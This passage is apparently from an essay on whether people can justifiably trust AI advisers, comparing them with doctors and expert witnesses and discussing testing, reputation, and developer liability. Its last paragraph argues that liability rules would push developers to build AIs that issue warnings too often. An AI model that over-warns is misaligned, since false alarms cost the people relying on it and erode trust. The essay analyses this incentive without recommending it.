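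In some ways, an AI is easier to test than a human expert. The company could run tests that no surgeon would sit through, such as giving the AI thousands of old planning decisions, asking it the same question in 20 different wordings, or running a copy without mentioning what is at stake. Goldman notes that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up an expert witness's record, but the company could start building the AI's record years before it needed to rely on a warning.

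*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that novices form better-justified beliefs by trying to assess experts' reliability. Patients seldom try to assess doctors on their own. Medical schools and licensing boards have already excluded many incompetent doctors, and a doctor who makes a serious mistake may be sued or lose the right to practise. Other doctors can examine the same patient and may gain from exposing the mistake. An AI cannot lose a licence or pay damages, and rival AIs may share its errors. The comparison with doctors may therefore justify trusting an AI only when similar institutions oversee it.

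Reputation may also be a weaker check on AI advisers than on human ones. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), people trusted a human technician less after a failure, but their trust in the AI did not measurably fall. The researchers did not test whether the two effects differed. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes earlier research in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. If customers blame the wrong system, developers have less to gain from making theirs reliable. Jones and colleagues also found that people followed AI advisers 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers.

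Governments and companies could build some of the missing institutions, for example by making developers pay for the harm their AI causes. But developers would be held liable for missed warnings more often than for false ones. If the AI fails to warn of a blackout that then happens, everyone will know and the developer may have to pay, whereas if the company heeds a false warning, nobody will find out that it was false. A developer would therefore do best to build an AI that warns too often, much as fear of lawsuits can lead doctors to order unnecessary tests. To correct this, a court or insurer would also have to penalise false warnings, which someone would first have to identify.
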